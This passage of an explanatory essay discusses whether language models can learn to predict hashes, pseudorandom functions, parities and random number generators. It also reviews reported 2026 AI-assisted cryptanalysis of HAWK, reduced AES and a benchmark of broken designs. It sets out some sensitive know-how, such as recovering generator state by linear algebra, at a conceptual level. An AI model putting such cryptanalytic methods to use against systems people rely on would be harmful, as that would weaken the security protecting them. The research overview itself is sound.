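Memorization can make a model seem able to compute or reverse a hash. The SHA-256 hash of "abc" appears on many web pages for programmers, so a model may well print it correctly without being able to run SHA-256. To recognize the hashes of the 1,000 popular passwords, a model could store all 256,000 bits, which would take about 71,000 weights at 3.6 bits each. Those hashes are probably easier for a language model to learn than the hash function.

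None of this helps with a new random input, because no model could store more than a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Models trained on large collections also keep little about any single passage. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on real text and used its loss to guess whether a given passage had been in the training data. On a scale where 50 is chance, the guesses scored about 96 with 19 million training passages and 55 with 171 million. A model will usually keep little of a random string that appears only once in a large collection, but it may store the whole string if it appears on thousands of pages.

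Developers could save computing time and storage by leaving permanently unpredictable tokens out of the loss. Strings that follow a label such as "SHA-256:" are easy to remove. In general, though, a high loss that never falls doesn't show that a token is unlearnable, as the cellular automata showed.

Comparing several models can help identify tokens that are still worth training on. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much separately trained models disagree about the next token, and compared this with how far their predictions were from a much stronger model's. For the larger public models, disagreement was a better guide to what a model could still learn than the model's own uncertainty. On the first character of a hash, well-trained models should all give each symbol a probability of 1/16, so they would be very uncertain but hardly disagree.

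Another approach is to choose data by how its loss falls. Finzi and colleagues examined an existing method that does this, ADO, which adjusts the mixture of training text during training. They estimated that it selected text with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did. The resulting models also did better on other tasks and other collections of text.

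## Learning a hidden rule from its outputs

A predictor that can run SHA-256 can perfectly predict a hash that follows its input. An untrained model can't run SHA-256 and must learn how from its training text. The function is public, and many documents explain it. *System Password Security* (2025), for example, gives the starting values and the steps. A model could in principle learn the function from such instructions as well as from examples of inputs with their hashes.

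Other functions depend on a secret key. A company might print a tag next to each customer number, calculated from the number and the key, so that it can later recognize forged numbers. A page with thousands of customer numbers and tags gives a predictor many examples of the function's outputs, but not the key. The tags can therefore be infeasible to predict, even though each number comes before its tag.

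### Pseudorandom functions

In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) defined what cryptographers now call a *pseudorandom function*, a family of functions with a short key for each one. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no feasible algorithm can tell the function's outputs from those of a truly random function, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. A truly random function from 128-bit strings to 128-bit strings would take 2¹³⁵ bits to write down, while a pseudorandom function's key can be as short as 128 bits.

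The construction uses a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. To compute the output for the input 101, the function stretches the key to twice its length and keeps the right half, because the first bit is 1. It then stretches that half and keeps the left half of the result, because the second bit is 0. The third bit is 1, so the right half of the next result is the output. The possible paths form a tree with the key at the root and one output at each leaf. With 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but reaching any leaf takes only 128 steps.

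The proof resembles the one that turns a test into a next-bit predictor. It replaces the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. A test that could detect any of these replacements could also be used to tell the generator's output from random strings. If one-way functions exist, then pseudorandom generators exist, and therefore pseudorandom functions do too.

Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984 that nobody can feasibly learn a pseudorandom function from examples. Servedio (2025) gives the argument in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Suppose a feasible training method could produce a model that predicts the function's one-bit outputs on new inputs with 51% accuracy. We could apply the method to any unknown function and check the model on 100,000 fresh inputs. If the function were truly random, its outputs on those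 inputs would be coin flips, and the model's accuracy would be within about half a percentage point of 50%. Accuracy near 51% would show that the function isn't random. We would then have a feasible test that distinguishes a pseudorandom function from a random one, and by definition no such test exists.

The argument treats training as an algorithm, so it covers every architecture, every feasible amount of data and every way of updating the weights. Goldreich and colleagues also proved a converse, so a family of functions is pseudorandom exactly when no feasible algorithm does noticeably better than guessing on the following test. The algorithm first sees the function's values at inputs of its choice, then picks a new input. It receives either the function's value there or a random string, and has to say which.

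A small number of examples is almost always enough to determine the key. Each one-bit output rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 138 examples there is only about a one in a thousand chance that any wrong 128-bit key still fits. The learner could find the right key by trying all 2¹²⁸, but that would take too much computation to be feasible.

None of this proves that SHA-256 is hard to learn in the forward direction. SHA-256 has no key, so a learner could have the whole program built in and need no examples.

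### Simple functions that are hard to learn

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, looked for the simplest functions that are still infeasible to learn. They started from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can make her own examples of decryption by encrypting messages she chooses and pairing each encrypted message with its original. If she could learn to decrypt from these examples, she could read other people's messages. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help her, because she could have made them herself.

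Decryption normally takes a long chain of calculations, but Kearns and Valiant found a way to move most of it into the input. Take a version of RSA that encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by N. With N = 55, the number 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13. To decrypt, the owner raises 13 to the power 27, an exponent that is easy to calculate from the factors 5 and 11. The eavesdropper doesn't know the exponent, but she can square 13 repeatedly and get its powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

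13, 4, 16, 36, 31

Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, multiplying the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers and keeping the remainder gives 7 again. If the input already contains the whole list, the only secret is which numbers to multiply. With a large N, learning this from examples is as hard as breaking the encryption.

Multiplying a list of numbers takes very few layers of logic. Kearns and Valiant could therefore show that several simple classes of functions are infeasible to learn if RSA is secure or certain numbers are hard to factor. The classes include formulas made from AND, OR and NOT, and shallow circuits that they describe as simplified neural networks. They also include *finite automata*, machines that read their input once and have a limited number of internal states. The results hold even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

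The inputs in these examples have a special form, such as a list of squares, but Qian (2026) proves a similar result in *Information Loss Is All You Need* for inputs drawn uniformly at random from a finite grid. If certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no feasible method can learn every neural network with two hidden layers from random inputs and exact outputs, even if the method is allowed to produce a different kind of model. Again, the data would be enough for a learner with unlimited time, since exhaustive search could identify a secret of N numbers from a number of examples proportional to N.

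*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) shows that any typical class of circuits is hard to learn if and only if it contains pseudorandom functions. Hard to learn here means that no efficient method can learn the class. The failure of gradient descent alone doesn't establish this, because gradient descent can fail on functions that other methods learn easily.

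### Parities are easy for algebra and hard for gradient descent

Suppose someone secretly selects some of the positions in a d-bit string. Each line of a text gives a random d-bit string, followed by the parity of its bits at those positions (1 if they include an odd number of 1s, 0 otherwise). Unlike in the Goldreich–Levin theorem, the selection is secret and the same on every line, while the string changes.

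Each line gives one linear equation about the secret selection. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 for selected positions and 0 for the others. The three lines "110 → 1", "011 → 1" and "111 → 0" mean, with arithmetic modulo 2:

v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1, and then v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1. For strings of 128 bits, 138 random lines determine the selection with a probability above 99.9%. Solving the equations takes about two million steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

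Neural networks do much worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer on random parities of d bits. The layer had 10d units, enough to represent any such parity. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 accuracy stayed at chance throughout training.

They explain this by showing that the gradient barely depends on which parity is the target. For each input x, let h(x) be the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, and r(x) the rate at which the network's output changes with a particular weight. With squared error, the average gradient depends on the target only through the average of h(x) × r(x).

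Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. A single function r can't correlate strongly with many targets that are uncorrelated with each other. In fact, its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to the average of r². If the target is a random parity, the expected squared correlation is therefore

average of r² / 2^d

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that carries information about the target is typically about 1/33,000 the size of r. For d = 128, it is about one part in 18 billion billion. A random batch of B examples adds noise of about 1/√B, so the network would need around 2^d examples before the information could be distinguished from the noise. A deeper or wider network wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the network computes its output.

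The parity and the first character of a hash both give a negligible gradient, but only the parity has a known feasible method for predicting it better than chance. That method combines the individual examples as equations, whereas gradient descent mostly relies on averages over them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove failure for a model of training in which every gradient contains a tiny error, so their result doesn't show that gradient descent can never learn parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the exact gradients on individual random inputs contain enough information to reconstruct the parity with the right algorithm. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that a network could learn any parity by ordinary gradient descent if someone designed its starting weights for the purpose. These weights wouldn't depend on which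 parity was the target.

### Hidden progress when few bits matter

A parity is easier to learn when the secret selection is small. If only three of 50 positions count, there are 19,600 possible selections, compared with 2⁵⁰ for an arbitrary parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of networks on parities of two, three or four bits in strings of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network, number of bits and string length, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random starts.

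The learning curves typically stayed flat for a long time and then changed suddenly, but Barak and colleagues found several signs that the networks weren't just searching blindly until they got lucky. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of their runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they saw different examples.

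According to Barak and colleagues, the gradient on the starting network already differs slightly between the relevant positions and the others. Each training step amplifies this difference, but the predictions stay close to chance until it is large, so a network can make steady progress while its loss curve stays flat. For an idealized network, they prove that the error rate stays at or above 49% for almost the entire training time.

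The number of steps still grows like a power of the string length n, with an exponent roughly proportional to the number k of relevant bits. When half of 128 positions are relevant, there are about 2¹²⁴ possible selections, and a method whose steps grow this way is far too slow. Linear algebra solves even this case if all the answers are correct, but it fails when a small share of them is wrong, because the equations then contradict each other. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the belief that no method can learn noisy parities fast enough.

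So a target may be unlearnable by gradient descent without being cryptographically hard. One model may be unable to predict it, while another with a better design, different training data or the right starting weights predicts it easily. Such changes don't make the hash of a random input predictable unless somebody finds a weakness in the hash.

### Transformers and random number generators

Ordinary software uses random number generators that are fast but not secure, which gives researchers hidden rules of intermediate difficulty. The simplest is the *linear congruential generator*. It multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by m:

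x_next = (a × x + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a start at 0, the sequence is 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. The numbers alternate between even and odd, though the sequence looks irregular. Moving four places along also adds 4 (mod 16), as from 0 to 4 to 8, so numbers four places apart have the same last two binary digits. In general, when m is a power of two and the sequence takes all m values before repeating, the k-th binary digit from the right repeats every 2^k numbers.

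Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many sequences with different values of a and c, then tested them on new values, so the model had to infer the rule from earlier numbers in the same sequence. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head succeeded after training on 100,000 sequences. Larger models succeeded with m up to 2³², and the amount of the sequence they needed to see grew roughly as the fourth root of m. When m was also new, models with at least three layers succeeded for m up to about 65,000.

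The researchers could also see how the small model did it. It had learned an efficient method that exploits a weakness of the generator. Its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th number and so on, where it could look back twice as far and copy one more binary digit. When the researchers let it attend only to its most important earlier position, it still copied the repeating digits but could no longer predict the others.

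*Permuted congruential generators* are designed to remove this weakness. They update a hidden number by the same rule but output only part of it, scrambled by shifting, combining and rotating its bits. Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* that transformers could predict these outputs too. With a 16-bit hidden number and 8-bit outputs, models trained on one type of generator were almost always right after seeing 128 outputs. A single model trained on several types reached over 90% accuracy after 512 outputs, and by then its internal activity differed clearly between the types. Even when a linear generator output only one bit of each number, a model predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

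| Generator | What was new in each test | Largest m learned | Earlier outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a and c | 2³² | Grows as about m^(1/4) |
| Linear | a, c and m | about 2¹⁶ | Grows as about m^(1/4) to m^(1/3) |
| Permuted | a and c, with the state partly hidden | 2²² | About ½√m for 90% accuracy |

Larger permuted generators took much more training. The dataset for m = 2¹⁶ had about 540 million tokens, and the one for m = 2²² had 5.4 billion, for a model with 52 million weights. At m = 2²⁰, a model trained from scratch reached only 4% accuracy at the 640th output after 75,000 steps. A model that started with the weights of one trained on m = 2¹⁸ succeeded. Mixing in a few sequences from a smaller generator at the beginning of training also helped. The rule was therefore learnable at m = 2²⁰, and the first model failed because of the order of training.

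The 128-bit version that the programming library NumPy uses by default is far larger than those tested in these experiments. If the pattern continued, a model would need ½√(2¹²⁸) = 2⁶³ earlier outputs, or about nine billion billion. Yet this generator isn't secure. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack that, given the multiplier, recovers the hidden number from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time.

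The designers of these generators wanted them to be fast and to pass standard statistical tests. A cryptographically secure generator has to pass every feasible test, which the linear generator does not. The differences between the first three numbers in the example are 3 and −1, so anyone who knows m can solve 3a = −1 modulo 16 and get a = 5. The first two numbers then give c. The method for learning parities also works against the Mersenne Twister, another widely used generator. Each output bit is a parity of bits in its hidden state, so linear algebra can recover the state from 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs.

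*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) shows how to construct transformers that run a linear generator or the Mersenne Twister, so a lack of computing ability doesn't explain the limits of the trained transformers. Training may fail to find weights that are known to exist. For a secure generator with a hidden seed, the theory predicts that no training method will find a working predictor once the seed is long enough. Success on a 22-bit version would prove little, because anyone can try all four million seeds.

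### Learning from text that shows the steps

A hard function can become easy to learn if the text also shows how to compute it. In the parity example, each line could give the running parity after every position. With the first and third positions selected, the string 111 would have the running parities 1, 1, 0. The second 1 in the string leaves the running parity unchanged, so the second position isn't selected. For strings of 128 bits, about 14 such lines are enough to reveal the whole selection, since every position almost certainly contains a 1 in at least one of them. Without the running parities, even linear algebra needs at least 128 lines.

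Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw the benefit in an experiment with images. Each example contained several small pictures of a line that sloped up or down, and the answer was a parity of the slopes. Networks that learned only from the final answer fell further behind as the number of pictures grew, and eventually made no progress. Networks that also received the correct slope for every picture learned much faster, training for 2,500 steps compared with 20,000 for the others.

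Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. The dataset has to include the intermediate steps, so that each new token is a simple function of the tokens before it. No efficient method can learn all such functions from inputs and final outputs alone, because some of them are pseudorandom.

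Intermediate steps make the text longer. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a function needs its *length complexity*, and shows that making each step harder can often reduce it. Earlier work on parities used a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the string, and Malach shows that a number proportional to the logarithm of the length can be enough. In an experiment, a network with 775 million weights and no attention layers learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. Its results were comparable to those of a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

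Malach's analysis treats every step as a separate function to learn, so the number of examples grows with the number of steps. A language model, however, uses the same weights for every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) show in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that with this reuse, if the text shows the steps, the number of examples grows at most with the logarithm of the number of steps, T. If the text shows only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to T. For a thousand steps, that is a factor of about 10 with the steps shown and up to 1,000 without them.

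The saving in computation may matter more. If it is feasible to find a rule that fits examples of a single step, it is also feasible to learn the whole process from text that shows the steps, but not necessarily from text that shows only final answers. Each step can be very simple. According to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), a single artificial neuron applied repeatedly can imitate any feedforward circuit that uses the same kind of neuron, and can still be learned efficiently from text that shows the steps.

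This doesn't undermine secret-key functions, because a text showing all the steps would reveal the key. The first step in the tree construction starts from the key, and the steps in the RSA example would show which numbers to multiply.

### Computing SHA-256 by hand

SHA-256 has no key to protect, so a text can include every step of the computation. The function processes a short message in 64 rounds. Each round calculates two new 32-bit words from the eight current ones and a word derived from the message, and shifts six of the current words along. Writing down only the new words and the words derived from the message takes about 1,400 hexadecimal characters for the hash of "abc".

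When text gives only inputs and hashes, a model gains almost nothing from learning part of the computation. If it carried out the first 60 of the 64 rounds correctly and then stopped, it would have none of the hash's eight words. After 61 rounds, it would have two. If the text also showed the intermediate steps, the model could lower its loss as soon as it learned to do part of one round, and all 64 rounds follow the same pattern.

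A model that has learned the steps of a hash can still fail to compute it reliably. In training, it always sees the correct earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on its own. A single wrong bit early on changes about half the bits of the final hash. If a model wrote each of 1,400 characters with 99.9% accuracy, it would get the whole calculation right only about a quarter of the time. With 99.99% accuracy, that would rise to 87%. The real calculation also needs intermediate results for the additions in each round, which would require either more text or more work per character. A model with access to a computer can run a hashing program instead.

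### Why shown steps don't shorten a preimage search

Text couldn't teach a model to get from the hash back to the input in the same way. The writer of the page of hashes could print the steps of the calculation in reverse order between the hash and the input, and each round is easy to undo for someone who knows the message word that went into it. But the message is what the predictor is trying to find, so the printed steps would contain new words that it couldn't guess, and the loss would move from the input to these words.

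No other arrangement of the steps can avoid this, because a feasible predictor likely to get every step right could generate the steps leading to the input and so invert the hash. Malach's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it applies only to functions that some efficient program can compute. If somebody discovered a fast way to invert SHA-256, worked examples could teach it to a model, but until then the text can't show the steps.

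A text can show the steps of a slow method, such as hashing one candidate after another, comparing each result with the target, and stopping at a match. Every token in such a text is easy to predict from the ones before it, so a model could learn the procedure from short examples. At 1,400 characters per trial, searching all 17,576 strings of three lower-case letters would take about 25 million characters. For a random 128-bit input, each step would be just as easy to predict, but the model would have to write about 2 × 10⁴¹ characters on average before it found a match.

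## How secure the hardness assumptions are in 2026

Writing out 2 × 10⁴¹ characters is infeasible, but that figure assumes there is no better method than trying candidates one by one, and nobody has proved this. People believe SHA-256 is infeasible to invert because cryptographers have tried since the early 2000s and nobody has reported success. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI call this kind of testing best practice in cryptography, where systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". In 2026, AI models were also used in such attempts and broke several systems other than SHA-256.

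### One-way functions and the shortest program

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if an older problem is hard, namely finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit.

A short program can print 121212121212121, or a much longer string with the same pattern. The digits 604848506483403574924 follow no obvious rule, so a program that prints them probably has to contain them. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of an n-bit string, or Kᵗ, is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t(n) steps. Kᵗ is never much more than n, because a program can contain the whole string, and it is rarely much less. There are fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits,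 so at most about one in a million 1,000-bit strings has such a program. An estimate of 1,000 would therefore nearly always be close, and the hard part is computing the exact value.

Liu and Pass call Kᵗ *mildly hard on average* if there is some polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm fails to compute Kᵗ exactly on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average for some polynomial time limit t(n) of at least 2n.

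The construction of a one-way function from this hardness starts with a function that reads a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert this function could find Kᵗ for a string z by looking for a preimage of (1, z), then of (2, z), and so on. The first ℓ for which (ℓ, z) has a preimage is the length of the shortest program that prints z within t(n) steps. So if Kᵗ is hard, inverting the function must fail on at least a small share of inputs, and an older theorem by Yao turns any such function into a fully one-way one.

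The other direction uses pseudorandom strings. Such a string has a short program, made up of the generator and the seed, while a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly could therefore distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones. But an algorithm that is only occasionally wrong might be wrong on exactly the pseudorandom strings, because they are rare among all strings. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator whose output is only slightly longer than its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are too common for a mostly correct algorithm to fail on all of them.

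The theorem replaces one open question with another. If a fast program could measure how far strings can be compressed, with only rare mistakes, one-way functions would not exist. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that predicting efficiently produced text would then be feasible in general.

AI models settled some related questions in 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as an easier first step towards P ≠ NP. It says that a polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant of a matrix, but not the permanent, which is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus. The two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many short logical conditions at once, takes time exponential in the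 number of variables.

Neither result settles whether P equals NP or whether one-way functions exist. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

The refutation doesn't give a fast way to invert SHA-256. One can rewrite a preimage search as a 3-SAT problem with about one variable for each logic gate in a SHA-256 circuit, which has on the order of 100,000 gates. Trying every assignment would then take about 2^100,000 steps, and a method could be vastly faster than that but still far slower than 2^128 trials.

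### What AI models found in cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two main attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public. The more serious one was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard because it should resist quantum computers. For the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, which Anthropic describes as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), JP Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the BLAKE family of hashes, estimates that a larger version, HAWK-512, has at most 108 bits of security instead of 128, and speculatively as few as 81. Attacking HAWK-512 is still impractical. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers have since withdrawn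 it from NIST's process, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

The other attack was against a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack covers only seven. Anthropic estimates that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it would still need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green considers the HAWK result much more important. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, Green (2026) points out that nobody can run the AES attack, so even the speed-up is a theoretical estimate.

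On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, which underlie NIST's new ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. One describes a theoretical quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

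Two days later, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty programs, but they name no algorithm and are withholding their methods. British officials also declined to name an algorithm. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the discovery is new and valid but poses no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

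The clearest public clue comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, without the need for a quantum computer. Nobody has shared the details with Mozilla, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain keys based on the elliptic-curve system ECDSA P-256 in March 2027, but Google's announcement doesn't mention the discoveries.

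It is also unclear whether RSA is affected. In *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, Tangermann (2026) writes that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing rumours that a lab had broken RSA-2048. Martin called such claims false on 1 December, before the US agencies' warning. The next day, US guidance still suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. So nobody outside a small circle knows whether Yudkowsky's first example, a product followed by its prime factors, is still as hard to predict as it was in 2023.

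His second example looks safer. Anthropic named only two hash functions in July, Poseidon and SHA-1 (which is older than SHA-256), and the attacks on both improved less than tenfold. The December statement doesn't mention hashes, but it says NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme made almost entirely from hashes, with SHA-256 as one of the options. A practical way to find SHA-256 preimages would very probably break it, so the companies presumably haven't found one.

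### Hashes have less structure to exploit

Green expects shared-key ciphers like AES to withstand AI better than public-key systems. A public-key system needs a mathematical problem that only the owner of a secret can solve quickly. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and all have a neat structure that an attacker might exploit. Shared-key ciphers don't need such a shortcut, so their designers can repeat simple operations until the result is too complicated to untangle.

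Aumasson extends this argument to hashes. BLAKE3, for example, is essentially a long sequence of XORs, additions and rotations of bits. If it used only XORs and rotations, every output bit would be a parity of input bits, and linear algebra could invert it, just as it can recover the secret parities that gradient descent failed to learn. Addition destroys this pattern by carrying digits from one position to the next, and XOR destroys the patterns that addition alone would leave. SHA-256 mixes the same kinds of operations.

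Aumasson adds that most known attacks on such functions rely on finding a small change in the input that alters the output in a statistically unusual way. Researchers have looked for attacks of this kind for decades, mostly without success, and he thinks language models are unlikely to discover a new class of attack.

*Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) similarly distinguishes mathematics from "muddle", and sees no reason why lattices should be immune to new mathematical discoveries. Two days later, Anthropic published its quantum attack on lattice problems. Everything disclosed since July fits the distinction fairly well, because the notable results concern public-key systems, while full AES remains unbroken.

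Still, nobody can prove that a function lacks exploitable structure. Designers try to remove such structure, and the evidence that they have succeeded is again that nobody has found any. Researchers have broken messy hashes before, publishing *collisions* (pairs of different inputs with the same hash) for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017. Aumasson explains that the SHA-1 attacks used input changes whose effects on the computation were predictable with exceptionally high probability.

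A collision doesn't reveal the input behind a given hash, so these failures would not have made the page of hashes predictable. Conversely, cryptographers proved that VSH, a hash based on RSA-like operations, resists collisions, but it turned out to be vulnerable to preimage attacks, which look for such an input. VSH had the kind of mathematical structure that BLAKE3 and SHA-256 avoid, so its weakness supports Aumasson's argument more than the MD5 and SHA-1 collisions do.

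*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI models on a wider sample of 191 cryptographic designs, including 50 hashes that entered the competition for the SHA-3 standard and didn't win. The models received the source code of each design and had to write a program that carried out an attack, so a theoretical improvement didn't count. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the designs. Fluri and colleagues knew of no attack fast enough to be practical on the other 142, and they also tested weakened versions at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the share of designs that each model broke.

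| Designs | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical attack known | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| None known, weakened to easy | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| None known, weakened to medium | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% | 30.7% |
| None known, weakened to hard | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
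| None known, full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

The last row overstates how good the models were at breaking designs. With two hours per task, they broke 14 designs at full strength between them, but ten of these had mistakes in the published code and two had gaps in the specification. Only SpoC and KINDI had a real flaw in the design. The models broke the hashes among the 14 only because of coding mistakes. When they easily broke hashes with known attacks, it was often because the hash had a simple internal structure. Khichidi-1, for example, reduced its running state to 32 bits.

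This supports the view that good hashes are hard for AI models to break, but the benchmark didn't include SHA-256 or the SHA-3 winner, and its hash tasks were mainly to find collisions. Progress has also been fast. Of the 49 designs with known attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine and Mythos 5 broke 42. Eight days before the companies' confirmation, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be astonishing luck if all current protocols survived AI mathematicians intact.

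### How a new algorithm would change the loss

If somebody published a fast way to invert SHA-256, the entropy of the page of hashes would stay the same. But we would learn that recovering the inputs had always been feasible and that the 128 bits of loss on each were reducible. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same point about the December weaknesses, which they say "have always existed". An estimate of irreducible loss on such text therefore depends partly on which algorithms people know.

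A partial weakness would hardly show in the loss. Suppose a shortcut makes the search for a 128-bit input 2²⁰ times faster, about the size of the drop from 128 to 108 bits for HAWK-512. A predictor that has time for 2⁴⁰ trials could then cover 2⁶⁰ candidates, and would find the input with probability 2⁻⁶⁸. By the earlier formula for rare correct guesses, this saves

2⁻⁶⁸ × (128 − 68) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits

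per line. To save about one bit per line, the shortcut would have to make the search 2⁸¹ times faster. Another factor of 128 would then remove almost all of the remaining 127 bits. The loss would stay flat through decades of steady progress in cryptanalysis and then collapse.

A statistical bias would lower the loss more gradually. If a quick calculation could predict one bit of the input with probability 1/2 + 2⁻¹⁰, a predictor could save about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ bits per line, or one bit in roughly 360,000 lines. The gain is small, but it comes from a signal that a large training set could contain, unlike the rare correct guess.

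Even a practical attack wouldn't immediately help a language model. An attack that takes an hour on a laptop is too slow for a model that has a fraction of a second to predict the next character. The model would need a much faster method, room to write out the steps, or access to a computer.

### Directed research or better prediction?

The published accounts of these discoveries describe models doing research, which is different from training on cryptographic text pushing a model to break the cryptography. For HAWK, several copies of Claude reviewed the literature, ran experiments and exchanged ideas for about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000. The researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management.

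The AES result needed more prompting. The first runs ended with messages saying that nothing easy was left to find. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible. Claude then rewrote the program that directed its agents so that they would look for new ideas. While Claude worked on seven-round AES, the researcher sent three more substantive prompts, mostly to stop it from looking for simple attacks or switching to another cipher. Claude produced the key idea after three days and had written about a billion tokens by the time it had refined the attack. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

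In both cases, people set the goal, and the model used tools and a great deal of computation after training to pursue it. Neither account mentions training on encrypted text or measures how well the model predicts such text.

The models may also have produced some of the benchmark results by recalling published attacks. Fluri and colleagues examined this with AIMer, a signature scheme. Researchers published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Four of six models recovered the secret when they could collect enough data, using a simpler method than the published one. None succeeded with the smallest amounts of data for which the published attack still works. This suggests that the models worked from the scheme's design, but Fluri and colleagues can't rule out recall for older schemes.

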